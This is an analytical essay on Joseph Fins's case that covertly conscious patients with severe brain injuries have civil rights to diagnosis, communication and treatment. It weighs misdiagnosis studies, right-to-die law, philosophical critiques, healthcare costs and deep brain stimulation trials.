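# Joseph Fins's argument for the rights of covertly conscious patients

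## The diagnoses and the neglect that Fins describes

Joseph Fins, a physician and medical ethicist at Weill Cornell Medical College, argues that many people with severe brain injuries are conscious but that hospitals and nursing homes regard them as unconscious. In his view, failing to find, communicate with and treat these patients violates their civil and disability rights. He set out the case at length in *Rights Come to Mind* (2015), which draws on interviews with more than 50 families and on his work with the neurologist Nicholas Schiff. The two direct a brain injury research consortium at Weill Cornell and Rockefeller University, where Schiff studies how injured brains recover and Fins interviews the patients' families.

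The book's central figure is Maggie Worthen. In May 2006, when she was 22 and a week from graduating from Smith College, a clot blocked the artery that supplies most of the brain stem. According to Newsweek (2016), one doctor advised her mother, Nancy, to let her die by removing the ventilator, another suggested forgoing a feeding tube, and an organ procurement organisation asked her to consent to organ donation. Nancy refused all three. Maggie began to breathe on her own and went to a rehabilitation unit, but after two months without visible progress the staff labelled her vegetative, which disqualified her from insurance cover for further rehabilitation. She moved to a nursing home.

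There Nancy saw Maggie laugh at her boyfriend's jokes and cry at a poem. But Maggie did nothing on command, and most of the staff thought Nancy was in denial. One doctor doubted the diagnosis because he noticed that Maggie's left eye sometimes followed a moving object. In 2008 Maggie travelled to New York, where one of the team asked her to look down if the woman at the foot of the bed was her mother. Schiff and Fins, who were at the bedside, recall in Scientific American's *In Search of Hidden Minds* that her left eye moved slowly down after several seconds.

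Maggie had been a swimmer, so the team asked her to imagine swimming while she was in the scanner, and her brain activity resembled that of a healthy volunteer doing the same. They then showed her playing cards and asked her to imagine swimming when the suit or face matched the ace of spades. Her responses were too regular to be chance, but they were wrong. She seemed to pick the club and the jack. Her answers were correct only when the researchers shifted every response back by one question. They attributed this delay to slow processing after damage to her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. They may well be right, but they found the delay after seeing the data, so the card test is weaker evidence than the swimming test.

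Over the following year she learned to use her eye to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether her father's name was Michael, but she could not ask any herself. Later she worked with an eye-tracking device. Neuroscience News' *Researchers Track Communication in Minimally Conscious Patient* describes her at her five-year college reunion, talking with classmates through a computer with a speech therapist's help. In *All Those Minds Left Behind*, Fins (2018) calls her yes and no answers through the tracker reliable. The article he wrote with Schiff more cautiously describes her progress as real but inconsistent. She died after pneumonia in August 2015, aged 31.

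### One patient, four diagnoses

A patient in a coma after a brain injury keeps his eyes shut, has no cycle of sleep and waking, and does not react even to pain. Most patients open their eyes within about two weeks. A patient who then blinks, sleeps and startles at a slammed door, but does nothing that looks deliberate, is in the vegetative state, awake but showing no sign of awareness. Some clinicians prefer the name unresponsive wakefulness syndrome.

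A patient whose eyes follow his sister across the room is in the minimally conscious state, which specialists defined in 2002 for patients who show definite but inconsistent signs of awareness. He may stop within hours and not do it again for a week. Clinicians diagnose "minimally conscious state minus" if he only follows things with his eyes or reaches for them, and "plus" once he obeys a spoken command or says an intelligible word. He is no longer considered minimally conscious when he can answer six yes-or-no questions in a row or use an object for its purpose, such as lifting a cup to his mouth. Each step up depends on an examiner's judgement that a movement was deliberate, which is one reason why *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* challenges the division.

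In cognitive motor dissociation, a term Schiff proposed in 2015, a patient follows commands in brain activity but not in behaviour. When an examiner tells the patient to open and close a hand, the hand doesn't move, but electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or a scanner that maps blood flow in the brain (fMRI) detect the pattern that healthy people produce on hearing the same instruction. The pattern comes and goes with the command. The diagnosis is made in addition to the older ones, since such a patient may look comatose, vegetative or minimally conscious at the bedside. It differs from locked-in syndrome, in which a paralysed patient with normal awareness can often hold a conversation through coded eye movements.

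Covert consciousness is the broader term, for any awareness that the bedside examination does not reveal. In *Covert consciousness*, Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues (2025) want clinicians to use the term with families, who struggle with the field's acronyms. They would restrict it to patients with no behavioural sign of consciousness, which excludes anyone in the minimally conscious state. The choice of definition therefore affects how many patients are counted as covertly conscious.

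### How a judgement of futility spread

Fins traces the neglect of these patients to the right-to-die movement. In 1972 the Scottish neurosurgeon Bryan Jennett and the American neurologist Fred Plum, who later taught Fins, named the persistent vegetative state in the *Lancet*. Jennett recalls in *The Vegetative State* that the condition had already been reported in 1899, in a fifteen-year-old tightrope walker who came out of a two-week coma "strangely awake" and died eight months later. Jennett and Plum preferred "persistent" to "permanent" because nobody yet had criteria for predicting that the state would last, and they wrote only that there *seems* to be wakefulness without awareness. Fins (2023), in *The Complicated Legacy of Terry Wallis and His Brain Injury*, admires both hedges. In 1994, however, a task force of medical societies declared the state permanent after three months if the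 cause was loss of oxygen, or after twelve months if it was a blow to the head. This rule stood until a 2018 practice guideline replaced "permanent" with "chronic".

By 1994 American courts had already relied on the diagnosis. Karen Ann Quinlan's parents wanted doctors to remove her ventilator, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled 7–0 in their favor on privacy grounds (University of Virginia School of Law, *Karen Ann Quinlan and the Right to Die*). Plum had testified as the court's neurologist. Chief Justice Richard Hughes wrote that the state had no interest in keeping her alive with "no realistic possibility of returning to any semblance of cognitive or sapient life". Fins (2016) notes in *Giving Voice to Consciousness* that the opinion paradoxically describes a state without awareness as unendurable.

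The US Supreme Court held in 1990, in the case of Nancy Cruzan, another vegetative patient, that competent adults may refuse life-sustaining treatment and that states may decide how much evidence they require of an incapacitated patient's earlier wishes. The dispute over Terri Schiavo, which divided her family and then the country in 2005, was partly about whether her vegetative diagnosis was correct. About once a decade, then, a case of severe brain injury drew the American public's attention, each time over whether to let the patient die.

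The reasoning in *Quinlan*, that treatment is futile because the patient will never again be aware, holds only if the diagnosis is correct and the condition is permanent. Fins argues that doctors applied the same conclusion to people who met neither requirement: patients a few days after an injury, whose course nobody could yet predict, and patients who had become minimally conscious unnoticed in a nursing home. He calls the resulting attitude therapeutic nihilism, the assumption that medicine has nothing useful to offer a group of patients, so nobody tries to diagnose or treat them. They instead receive custodial care, long-term nursing that keeps them alive without active rehabilitation.

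Such an assumption is hard to refute from inside a hospital, because a patient who dies after treatment is withdrawn has no chance to recover. McDonough (2026), in *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma*, cites research that 70% of intensive-care deaths from traumatic brain injury follow such withdrawals, often within three days. That figure does not show how many of these patients would have woken. Fins's interviews cannot show this either, because he met the families through a research programme for survivors. The interviews are good evidence of how neglect happens, but they do not reliably show how common it is.

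His favourite counterexample is Terry Wallis, an Arkansas man whose doctors believed a 1984 car crash had left him permanently unconscious. Over the years his family thought they saw signs of awareness and asked for a neurologist to reassess him, but they were told it would cost too much and make no difference. In 2003, after 19 years, he said "Mom" and then "Pepsi". Within weeks he was speaking more fluently, though he still thought Ronald Reagan was president. His mother, Angilee, later told Fins that one morning in the early 1990s a nursing home aide had called her in because Terry was upset. His roommate had died in the night, tangled in the bedsheets, and Terry lay with his eyes wide open and would not sleep.

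When Fins and his colleagues went through Wallis's medical records, they concluded that he had been minimally conscious since a few months after the crash, before that category existed. His case therefore shows that a conscious man could be labelled vegetative for most of 19 years, and that a minimally conscious patient can improve very late, but not that someone can recover after two decades of true unconsciousness. Scans by Schiff's group suggested that new nerve fibres had grown in his brain. In 2022 he caught pneumonia, and according to his sister, his doctors advised against a ventilator because they could not imagine that his life was worth living. The family insisted on one. He died that March, at 57, with no suitable lung rehabilitation available near his home.

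### How often the bedside examination misses awareness

The figure Fins quotes most is a misdiagnosis rate of 41%, which comes from *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2009), a study of 103 patients in a Belgian network of hospital units and rehabilitation centres. The researchers compared the diagnosis each patient's medical team had agreed on with the result of one examination using the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, a structured test that credits a response to command only if the patient produces it in three of four trials. Of the 44 patients whom the teams considered vegetative, 18 were minimally conscious on the scale. The sign the teams missed most often was purposeful eye movement, which is also what one doctor noticed in Maggie Worthen.

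With only 44 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 28% to 56%. The examiners also knew the team's diagnosis before they began, which could have encouraged them to find something new. Fins has described the study as one of nursing home patients with traumatic injuries, but neither was a condition of recruitment, and only 39 of the 103 patients had a traumatic head injury. The study's setting also complicates his history, because Belgian teams were making errors at about the rate that earlier studies had reported from the United States and Britain. The American *Quinlan* case can hardly explain why a nurse in Liège would miss a patient's eye movements. Schnakers and colleagues blame unstructured observation, which can be remedied with a standard scale and does not require a scanner.

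A scale still cannot detect awareness in a patient who is unable to move at all. For such patients, the turning point was a 2006 experiment by the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues on a 23-year-old woman who was apparently vegetative five months after a traffic accident. Inside an fMRI scanner, she heard instructions to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her home. The tennis instruction raised activity in an area involved in planning movement, and the home instruction raised activity in areas used for navigation. Both patterns matched those of healthy volunteers. The patterns did not appear when Owen's group played the same words to healthy people without instructing them to imagine anything, which suggests that the word "tennis" does not trigger the response by itself, without a decision to obey.

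Other centres then adopted Owen's method, mostly with small groups of patients, and their pooled results now provide the largest estimate. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) gathered data on 353 adults from six centres in several countries for *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Fins and Schiff are co-authors, and Schiff led the project, though the statistician who analysed the results did not help collect them. The task is tiring. According to Scientific American's *1 in 4 Unresponsive People with Brain Injuries May Be Conscious*, the commands repeat for 15 to 30 seconds and then stop in each of six to eight rounds, and Schiff, who has tried the task in the scanner, calls it hard.

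Of 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 followed them on fMRI or EEG, which is the source of the widely repeated "one in four". But 32 of those 60 were in the minimally conscious state minus, so the bedside examination had already found them conscious and had missed only their understanding of language. Among the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (one in five) followed commands on fMRI or EEG, and this is the figure that applies to Fins's claim that medicine mistakes conscious people for unconscious ones.

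The figure also does not represent all such patients, because the researchers studied whoever was available, including long-term survivors whose caregivers had enrolled them at a research hospital. The proportion who passed ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. Schiff told the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that up to 100,000 Americans might have some level of hidden consciousness, but the variation between centres makes this a guess at the order of magnitude.

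The study's other result cuts the opposite way. Of 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, 69 failed the same brain tests. These people were plainly conscious, and the tests caught only 38% of them. A failed test therefore tells a family very little, and some arithmetic shows how little. As an illustration, take a patient with a 30% chance of being conscious before the test. Suppose that the test detects 38% of conscious patients and wrongly passes 5% of unconscious ones. Then:

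- chance of consciousness after a failed test = (0.30 × 0.62) / (0.30 × 0.62 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 22%
- chance of consciousness after a passed test = (0.30 × 0.38) / (0.30 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 77%

All three inputs are assumptions. The 30% prior is arbitrary. The 38% detection rate comes from patients who could follow commands at the bedside, and covertly conscious patients may do better or worse. The 5% false-positive rate is the weakest, because measuring it would require a group of brain-injured patients known to be unconscious, and nobody has one. Raising it from 1% to 15% only moves the probability of consciousness after a failed test from 21% to 24%, but it lowers the probability after a passed test from 94% to 52%.

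The same calculation can be reversed to estimate how many of the 140 patients were conscious, given that 28 passed. If the test misses 62% of conscious patients and wrongly passes 5% of the others, a pass rate of 20% implies that about 45% of the group were conscious. If it wrongly passes 20% of the others, the same pass rate would be expected even if none were conscious. Bodien and colleagues give reasons to think the rate of false passes is low, chiefly that the statistical thresholds were strict and the task demands minutes of sustained effort. They also report that fMRI and EEG results agreed barely more than chance would predict, which they attribute to fluctuating awareness or to the two methods measuring different things. Since a pass on either test counted, patients who had both had two chances of a false pass.

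Newer work tries to avoid relying on a patient's response to commands. Aubinet and colleagues describe a test in which a magnetic pulse stimulates the brain through the skull and EEG measures the complexity of the response. It misses about 5% of minimally conscious patients and finds high complexity in about 20% of vegetative ones. If the 5% miss rate applied to our imagined patient, with the other assumptions unchanged, a failed test would lower his chance of being conscious from 30% to about 2%. This test relies more on theory than asking a patient to imagine tennis, which gives evidence of a deliberate act. A complex response counts as evidence only if one accepts that consciousness goes with that kind of brain activity. Researchers at Stony Brook have built an AI tool, SeeMe, to detect facial movements too small for the eye to see, and Stony Brook Medicine's *Breakthrough Study Sheds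 Light on Consciousness and Recovery After Brain Injury* reports signs of awareness four to eight days before clinical examinations found them. The Curing Coma Campaign Collaborators (2025), in *Covert Consciousness: Epistemic Limits of Its Definition and Detection*, still call for systematic validation and minimum reporting standards for all these tests.

The nihilist has a stronger case on whether a positive result predicts recovery. In 2019 Jan Claassen's group at Columbia University tested 104 unresponsive patients soon after their injuries, and according to NEJM Journal Watch, 16 had brain responses to commands. McDonough credits this study with finding that 41% of patients with such responses could look after themselves within a year, against 10% of those without. No whole number out of 16 patients comes to 41%, so the percentages probably belong to a later follow-up by the same group.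 Either way the gap is large, and in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *One in Four Brain-Injured Unresponsive Patients Show Signs of Hidden Consciousness* Claassen says that the condition, known as cognitive motor dissociation, may predict recovery better than age or the cause of the injury. But McDonough notes that other studies have found no link with prognosis. Claassen's patients were also in intensive care, and a response in the first weeks may mean something quite different from one in a patient who has lain in a nursing home for years. Claassen conceded in 2024 that no specific treatment for the condition yet existed.

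## The claim that recognising consciousness is a civil right

Suppose that one in five patients in a coma or vegetative state really can follow commands. A hospital director could accept that figure and still regard looking for these patients as optional, something to do when a research team happens to be in the building. In the lecture he gave to the Society for Neuroscience in 2015, Fins denies that it is optional. He calls the recognition and engagement of consciousness a civil right, "neither discretionary nor a mere entitlement". He does not argue in numbered steps, but the lecture and *Rights Come to Mind* rest on these:

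1. Some patients whom hospitals and nursing homes treat as unconscious are conscious.
2. Cutting a conscious person off from other people wrongs him.
3. Misdiagnosis and custodial care cut these patients off.
4. Means exist to find them and to engage with at least some of them.
5. Disabled people have a right to inclusion in the community.
6. So society owes these patients diagnosis and engagement, and may not treat either as a favour.

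The misdiagnosis studies support the opening claim. Fins bases the claim about isolation partly on a 2005 experiment in which Schiff and Joy Hirsch played minimally conscious patients stories recorded by loved ones. The patients' brain networks responded to the stories but not to the same recordings played backwards. Fins concluded that medicine had been treating such patients as exiles even though they respond to language.

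He also tells the story of Don Herbert, a firefighter from Buffalo. A roof beam struck Herbert in December 1995. He spoke a few words early in 1996, then spent nine years seemingly vegetative. During that time his wife wrote to medical centres around the country for help. In 2005 a rehabilitation doctor tried a mix of drugs, and Herbert began to speak fluently. When his thirteen-year-old son Nicholas telephoned, Herbert did not believe it was him, because he thought Nicholas was still a baby and couldn't talk. Herbert talked with family and friends for nearly sixteen hours and said that he had been gone a long time.

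Herbert's story doesn't quite show that he had been lonely. He thought his teenage son was still a baby, so he probably hadn't been aware of nine years passing. Some isolated patients may feel little of their isolation. But Herbert lost nine years with his son whether or not he felt them pass, so a patient can be wronged without feeling lonely.

Fins titles this part of the lecture "A Right to Consciousness", but the six steps support only a right to be looked for and spoken to. A right to have one's consciousness increased, with drugs or electrodes, needs further argument. The right to diagnosis must belong to everyone who *might* be conscious, because if only conscious patients held it, nobody could claim it until after the test. Fins's thought experiment, in which the reader lies in bed conscious and unable to show it, works best as an argument for this wider right.

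### Neurosegregation and the civil-rights comparison

Fins says he uses the word neurosegregation "with grave intent". He means keeping conscious people in chronic care facilities, far from those who love them and without an accurate diagnosis or access to treatments that might help.

The comparison with racial segregation is apt in one important way, because in both cases the exclusion produces its own justification. Officials who gave Black children worse schools could then cite the children's results. Staff who believe a patient is unconscious don't try to communicate with him, so they never see evidence that he could. Outside evidence can break this circle. After the swimming scan, Nancy Worthen told Fins, friends and neighbours "are thinking about her differently".

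The comparison with civil rights is weaker when it comes to the remedy. Much of civil-rights law required institutions to stop excluding people who could already take part. If a nursing home had stopped excluding Maggie Worthen, her injury would still have kept her from speaking, and somebody would have had to supply the eye tracker and the therapist. Disability rights are a closer precedent, since a ramp also costs money. A harder problem is that racial exclusion was wrong whatever anyone found out about the people excluded, whereas Fins's claim depends on whether each patient is conscious, which someone has to establish with imperfect tests.

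A claim against society also does not specify which hospital staff should act. In *Covert Consciousness and Covert Ethics*, Guidry-Grimes (2020) disputes a couple of the book's arguments but agrees that these patients are neglected and that health systems are unprepared for them. She uses Fins's work to consider what advocating for them involves at the bedside and in an organisation's policies.

### A right to care beside the right to die

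American law developed the right to die as a negative right, a right to be left alone, which obliges doctors to stop treatment. A right to care is a positive right, so someone must provide the care and usually someone must pay for it.

Fins thinks that ethicists who write about the brain focus too much on negative rights. His example is Chile, where voters in 2022 rejected a draft constitution that included "neurorights", protections for the brain and mental privacy. On the Carnegie Council podcast *Neuroethics* (2023), he worried that rules against intruding on the brain could block deep brain stimulation and even brain scans, and he pointed out that a surgeon cannot remove an inflamed gallbladder without entering the body. Consent would solve this problem for most people, but patients who cannot consent would depend on how the law treated a surrogate's consent. A badly drafted prohibition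 would therefore do the most harm to the people Fins wants to help.

Fins would preserve the right to die. He and Schiff wrote in 2010 that care should be guided by the wishes a patient stated, or recorded in an advance directive, while still competent. On that view, a family may stop treatment even for a plainly conscious patient if that is what the patient wanted. Fins objects to stopping treatment before anyone can tell how the patient will do.

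*Empiricism and Rights Justify the Allocation of Health Care Resources* (Giacino, Bodien and colleagues, 2021), a commentary that Fins and Schiff co-signed, cites a study of 37,931 people with severe traumatic brain injury at 825 trauma centres. Doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 7,864 of them, typically about three days after admission. The 2018 guideline advises clinicians not to suggest in the first 28 days that the prognosis is universally poor. Withdrawal was also more common among white patients, patients on Medicare or without insurance, and patients in the Midwest and Northeast. Some of this may reflect what families in different groups want, but differences in prognosis seem unlikely to explain the regional variation.

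Fins's argument tends to understate a drawback of waiting. While a patient depends on a ventilator, removing it can end his life. A month later he may breathe unaided, as Karen Ann Quinlan did after doctors removed her ventilator, and a family who knows he would have refused such a life must then decide whether to withdraw his feeding tube.

The English case *W v M* (2011) shows how the two rights can conflict. A woman known as M had brain damage from viral encephalitis, and doctors considered her vegetative for almost four years. When her family asked a court to let them end tube feeding, a new examination found her minimally conscious. M had told relatives and friends several times that she would not want to live like this. Her carers testified that she wept at certain songs, but also that she tapped her wrist to fast music and seemed to enjoy the garden. The judge gave her earlier remarks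 little weight and refused the application. He would have followed a written directive, and the feeding would have stopped if she had been vegetative.

So M's family lost a choice because M was found to be conscious. Fins can reply that the court was wrong by his standard, since M had stated a preference. This is a fair reply, but it requires courts to treat consciousness as a reason for care without also treating it as a reason to overrule the patient, which this court did not do.

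Fins also argues for a positive right using the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. They judge a society by what its members are actually able to do and be, because a person may have a right on paper but be unable to use it. Freedom of speech, for example, is of little use to a man who cannot produce a word. Fins values access to communication devices, drugs and rehabilitation because it gives patients the capability to communicate, and through that to belong to a community. He develops the same idea in criticising the Chilean draft in *The Unintended Consequences of Chile’s Neurorights Constitutional Reform*.

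This approach avoids the main problem with the segregation comparison because it doesn't require a wrongdoer. It starts from what the patient cannot do, whether the cause is a nursing home or a blood clot. Its own weakness is that some patients will gain very little capability however much anyone spends on them, so it needs a further principle for deciding when to stop.

### Whether the diagnosis can carry the weight

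If rights depend on consciousness, somebody has to decide who is conscious. Fischer and Truog argue in *The Problems With Fixating on Consciousness in Disorders of Consciousness* (2017) that there may be no sharp line between the vegetative and minimally conscious states, because consciousness is not all or nothing. Even if there were one, they argue, doctors could not tell on which side many patients fall. They want decisions to depend less on the diagnosis and more on the patient's observable behaviour and characteristics, judged by that patient's own values.

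In a reply that same year, Fins and Schiff said their critics had treated changing conditions as fixed. Patients pass through the vegetative and minimally conscious states, which have different prognoses. The states also differ biologically, since widely separated brain regions can still work together in the minimally conscious state but do not in the vegetative state. Doctors always act on probabilities, and Fins and Schiff would rather treat an unconscious patient as conscious than make the opposite mistake.

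The reply deals well with uncertainty but less well with the claim that consciousness comes in degrees, because Fins and Schiff concede that patients at the lower end of the minimally conscious state may function no differently from vegetative ones. They say the two groups differ in prognosis, but that bases the right on something other than consciousness. An unconscious patient a week after a car crash may have better prospects than someone who has been minimally conscious for ten years, and would then have the stronger claim if the right depended on prognosis. Fins needs present consciousness to explain why isolation is wrong and future recovery to explain why rehabilitation is worthwhile, and he often conflates the two.

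Fischer and Truog's proposal would miss covertly conscious patients, who show no behaviour to observe, unless their "characteristics" include brain responses. McAdams, Conley and Donovan, in *Cogitas Ergo Es?*, defend the proposal on grounds that Fins might find more agreeable. They think that a patient matters because he is human, and that his value should not depend on how much cognition doctors perceive in him. This view would protect covertly conscious patients without a scan, but it would protect unconscious patients just as much, which is further than Fins goes.

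### Whether consciousness favours keeping a patient alive

In disputes like the one over Terri Schiavo, both sides usually assume that evidence of consciousness is a strong reason to preserve life. In *Brain Damage and the Moral Significance of Consciousness*, Kahane and Savulescu (2009) doubt this. They suggest that the morally relevant kind is phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the patient. A patient who has it can enjoy a visit but can also be in pain or despair. Kahane and Savulescu conclude that consciousness might give stronger reasons *not* to prolong a patient's life, and that these might be stronger still if the patient retains much of his mental capacity.

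Wilkinson, Kahane and colleagues (2009), in *Functional neuroimaging and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from vegetative patients*, apply this to people whom scans identify as conscious. They suggest that a fully aware person who cannot signal to anyone might be worse off than a prisoner in the harshest solitary confinement. But they also note that a conscious patient may take pleasure in his family, and that in one survey people with locked-in syndrome rated their mental well-being about as high as healthy people of the same age did. The locked-in respondents could communicate, though, so their answers may not apply to patients who cannot.

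In 2009 they wrote that no vegetative patient whom a scan had identified as conscious was known to have regained independence. Claassen's findings in intensive-care patients have since suggested that some do.

The comparison with solitary confinement also helps Fins's argument more than it hurts it. Solitary confinement is terrible in large part because nobody talks to the prisoner, and people can choose to talk to a patient in a nursing home. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* argues that these patients can have lives worth living whether one measures a life by pleasure, satisfied desires or objective goods. Whether they do may depend largely on their care. A patient who is free of pain, takes part in family life and has enough to occupy his mind is in a very different position from one who lies unstimulated in a long-term ward. It would be perverse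 to treat misery caused by neglect as a reason to let a patient die.

Kahane and Savulescu's argument does not refute a right to be found and engaged, because that right does not require anyone to prolong life. But it does rule out an easy inference from Fins's conclusion, because finding that a patient is conscious establishes that his experience matters, but not that he is better off alive.

A related doubt is how much status consciousness confers. Some philosophers hold that a patient's welfare counts if he can feel, but that full personhood also requires using information in thought and action. A patient who can repeatedly imagine playing tennis on request seems to meet this further requirement, though one who only follows a mirror with his eyes may not. Fins does not have to settle this, since infants and people with advanced dementia have civil rights without passing any such test.

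### Patients who are unconscious, or whose tests are negative

Fins (2016), in *Neuroethics and Disorders of Consciousness*, bases duties to patients on their diagnosis. Minimally conscious patients can perceive pain, so doctors owe them neuropalliative care, the relief of pain and distress in people who may be unable to report either. Patients with intact but underactive brain networks are owed help to communicate. A patient who really is unconscious has no claim to either on these grounds, because he cannot feel pain or miss the company of others.

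It doesn't follow that he is owed nothing. Unconscious people have at least one right, the right to die. Courts let Quinlan's family act because what she would have wanted still mattered when she could no longer want anything. If past wishes can oblige doctors to stop treatment, they might also sometimes oblige doctors to continue it. *Current controversies and irresolvable disagreement*, on the dispute over the French patient Vincent Lambert, argues that communities should decide whether public money may be used to keep vegetative patients alive indefinitely, and that there is no obvious fairness objection if a family pays.

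Fins is sometimes surer than he should be about who belongs in this group, since a doctor cannot tell by looking which patients are permanently unconscious. In The Hastings Center's *Brain Injury Neuroscience and Neuroethics*, he treats questions about awareness and recovery as "decidedly settled in the negative" for permanently vegetative patients such as Schiavo. Yet he admires Jennett and Plum's hedge about awareness, and on the Carnegie Council podcast he said that 20% of patients emerge after the old cut-off for permanence.

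A negative test raises the same difficulty. Fins and Schiff would rather waste effort on an unconscious patient than neglect a conscious one, which suggests a way to handle it. Let *p* be the chance that a patient is conscious, *H* the harm of neglecting him if he is, and *W* the harm of wasting effort if he isn't. The effort is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *H*). If neglecting a conscious patient is nine times as bad as wasting effort on an unconscious one, the threshold is 10%. Failing a command test would lower a patient's chance of being conscious from 30% to about 22%, so the effort would still be worthwhile.

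The threshold depends on the proposed action. Talking to a patient takes almost no effort, so it makes sense even when the patient is very unlikely to be conscious, while months of intensive therapy require a higher probability. Fins himself takes one of the easiest precautions. In the 1990s he heard the novelist Saul Bellow describe lying in intensive care, aware and hallucinating, while everyone around him thought he was in a coma. Since then Fins has asked colleagues on ward rounds to discuss a patient's prognosis in the hallway rather than at the bedside.

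### Who pays

A positive right becomes expensive when it includes months of therapy. Many people with severe brain injuries are young and otherwise healthy and can live for years, and *Burying our mistakes* acknowledges that treating many more of them aggressively may not be sustainable. It also counts a harm that budgets leave out, the deaths of patients who would have recovered well if doctors had continued treatment.

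In *Raqeeb, Haastrup, and Evans*, Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2022) discuss British disputes over critically ill children on ventilators, in which judges have struggled to identify a child's best interests and have sometimes reached inconsistent conclusions. They propose openly limiting treatment by distributive justice instead, meaning what a fair division of resources allows. Fins replied that they misdescribe the minimally conscious state. This matters because anyone who thinks the condition is fixed will underestimate what treatment might achieve. In his 2015 lecture, Fins cited research that found only a weak relation between how long patients had been minimally conscious and how well they eventually did. Still, a better description would correct the estimate of benefit without changing the principle of rationing.

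The philosophers Andrew Peterson, Sean Aas and David Wasserman (2021) try to justify the spending without first settling who is conscious. They ask whether patients with disorders of consciousness, as a group, can expect to benefit. If enough of them do, the spending is justified even though nobody can identify in advance who will benefit. They add that health systems could count the opportunities a treatment opens up, since well-being is hard to measure in these patients.

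Giacino and colleagues endorse the approach and note that about 20% of patients who enter inpatient rehabilitation unable to follow commands eventually live independently and could return to work or school. That is impressive, but only about one in five survivors of moderate to severe traumatic brain injury receives any inpatient rehabilitation. Those who do probably had better prospects to begin with, and some would have recovered without it.

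Whether patients would have recovered without rehabilitation can determine whether it is cost-effective, as a made-up example shows. British health economists measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and the body that advises the National Health Service generally accepts treatments costing up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Suppose rehabilitation costs £60,000 per patient and one patient in five gains 10 QALYs. The average gain is 2 QALYs per patient, at £30,000 each, which is just within the limit. If half of those recoveries would have happened without rehabilitation, the cost doubles to £60,000 per QALY, which is above the limit.

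Graham (2021), in *The Cost of Compassion*, doubts that counting opportunities would justify treating these patients. They have so few opportunities that treatment can usually add only a few more, even where it greatly improves their lives. A system that maximised opportunity might spend everything on patients who wake within two weeks. Graham would instead justify treatment by compassion, with case-by-case exceptions to the usual limits. This approach is humane and probably closer to how health systems behave, but an exception that a family must win on appeal is the kind of discretionary help that Fins says is not good enough.

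Other critics criticise Peterson, Aas and Wasserman from the opposite side. They argue that staying neutral about whether these patients have rights is itself morally risky, because violating a person's rights is worse than failing to maximise welfare. Doctors, they say, should presume personhood. Giacino and colleagues likewise want civil and disability rights to come before any economic model, though they are pleased that economic analysis supports the same conclusion.

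Even if the right comes first, its extent still has to be decided. The list of priorities with which Fins closed his lecture begins with cheap items, including an official diagnostic code for the minimally conscious state, regular re-examination and pain relief. The objection from cost has little force against these, but far more against implants and open-ended rehabilitation. Giacino and colleagues summarise the view of those who defend these patients' rights as holding that the rights stand unless they erode those of equally deserving people, a condition that makes budgets relevant again.

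## The claim to treatment, communication devices and a say in decisions

Fins considers brain implants necessary, though they are among the most expensive things he asks for. His capabilities argument is that a right to inclusion is of little use to a patient who has no way to communicate. Under the 2006 UN disability convention, disabled people should have the support services they need to live in the community. Fins counts technology that restores a patient's voice among these services, and he calls functional communication, the reliable exchange of meaning, the "holy grail".

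Fins expects communication devices to reconnect patients with the people who knew them and give them back some control over their care. Maggie Worthen's eye tracker did a little of both. On the Carnegie Council podcast, Fins added that the technology that revealed these patients' awareness can also help them communicate, since a patient who imagines playing tennis to show that he is aware could imagine it again to mean "yes".

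Nobody can have a right to a treatment that doesn't work, so the strength of this claim depends on what the devices can do.

### Stimulating the thalamus

Greg Pearson was 38 and had spent most of the previous six years in a minimally conscious state after an assault. At his best he sometimes followed a command by moving his eyes. He did not speak and was fed through a tube.

Schiff, Fins and their colleagues thought that the networks in his brain were largely intact but underactive because they were getting too little arousal from the brain stem. Fins compares such a brain to a motorway with no traffic. The team chose deep brain stimulation, in which a generator in the chest sends pulses to electrodes implanted in the brain, much as a pacemaker sends them to the heart. Surgeons placed the electrodes in the central thalamus, which connects to areas across the cortex, on both sides of the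 brain.

The team published the results in *Nature* in 2007. With stimulation, Greg could speak in sentences of six or seven words and recite the first 16 words of the Pledge of Allegiance. He could chew and swallow, so he ate by mouth for the first time since the assault. He also controlled his limbs better. He told his mother he loved her, and on a shopping trip to Old Navy he said which clothes he wanted.

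*Neuromodulation to Promote Recovery Following Traumatic Brain Injury*, a review from July 2026, describes the study as a double-blind crossover, which means that the researchers compared Greg with the stimulator on and off, while neither he nor his examiners knew when it was on. Because of this design, and because his condition had been stable for years, hope or chance is unlikely to explain his gains. But a single case can't show how often the operation works, especially since the team had picked Greg as someone it might help.

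Fins says the team looked for people whose chance of natural recovery had passed, but he argues elsewhere that time spent in the minimally conscious state predicts little about who will emerge from it. If he is right about that, nobody could have known that Greg's chance had passed, and the evidence rests mainly on comparing how he did with the stimulation on and off.

The same group's next trial was in people with much milder impairments. *Thalamic deep brain stimulation in traumatic brain injury* (Schiff, Giacino and colleagues, 2023) describes six people who had electrodes implanted between 3 and 18 years after moderate to severe injuries. One was Gina Arata, who had been about to apply to law school when a car crash left her struggling to concentrate in a job sorting mail. After the operation, she could list fruit and vegetables from a grocery aisle, but when a researcher switched the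 device off she couldn't name any.

The main measure was a timed test in which people join up scattered letters and numbers. The team withdrew one participant for not following the protocol. The other five got faster by 15% to 52%, against a target of 10%. Because people tend to get faster at such a test with practice, the trial was to end with a blinded phase in which half the participants' stimulators would be turned off. Bai and Erickson (2023) report in *Brain implants revive cognitive abilities long after traumatic brain injury* that two participants refused to risk this, which suggests that they valued the device. Only one of the remaining three lost stimulation, so the trial had a single control, who became 34% slower within three weeks.

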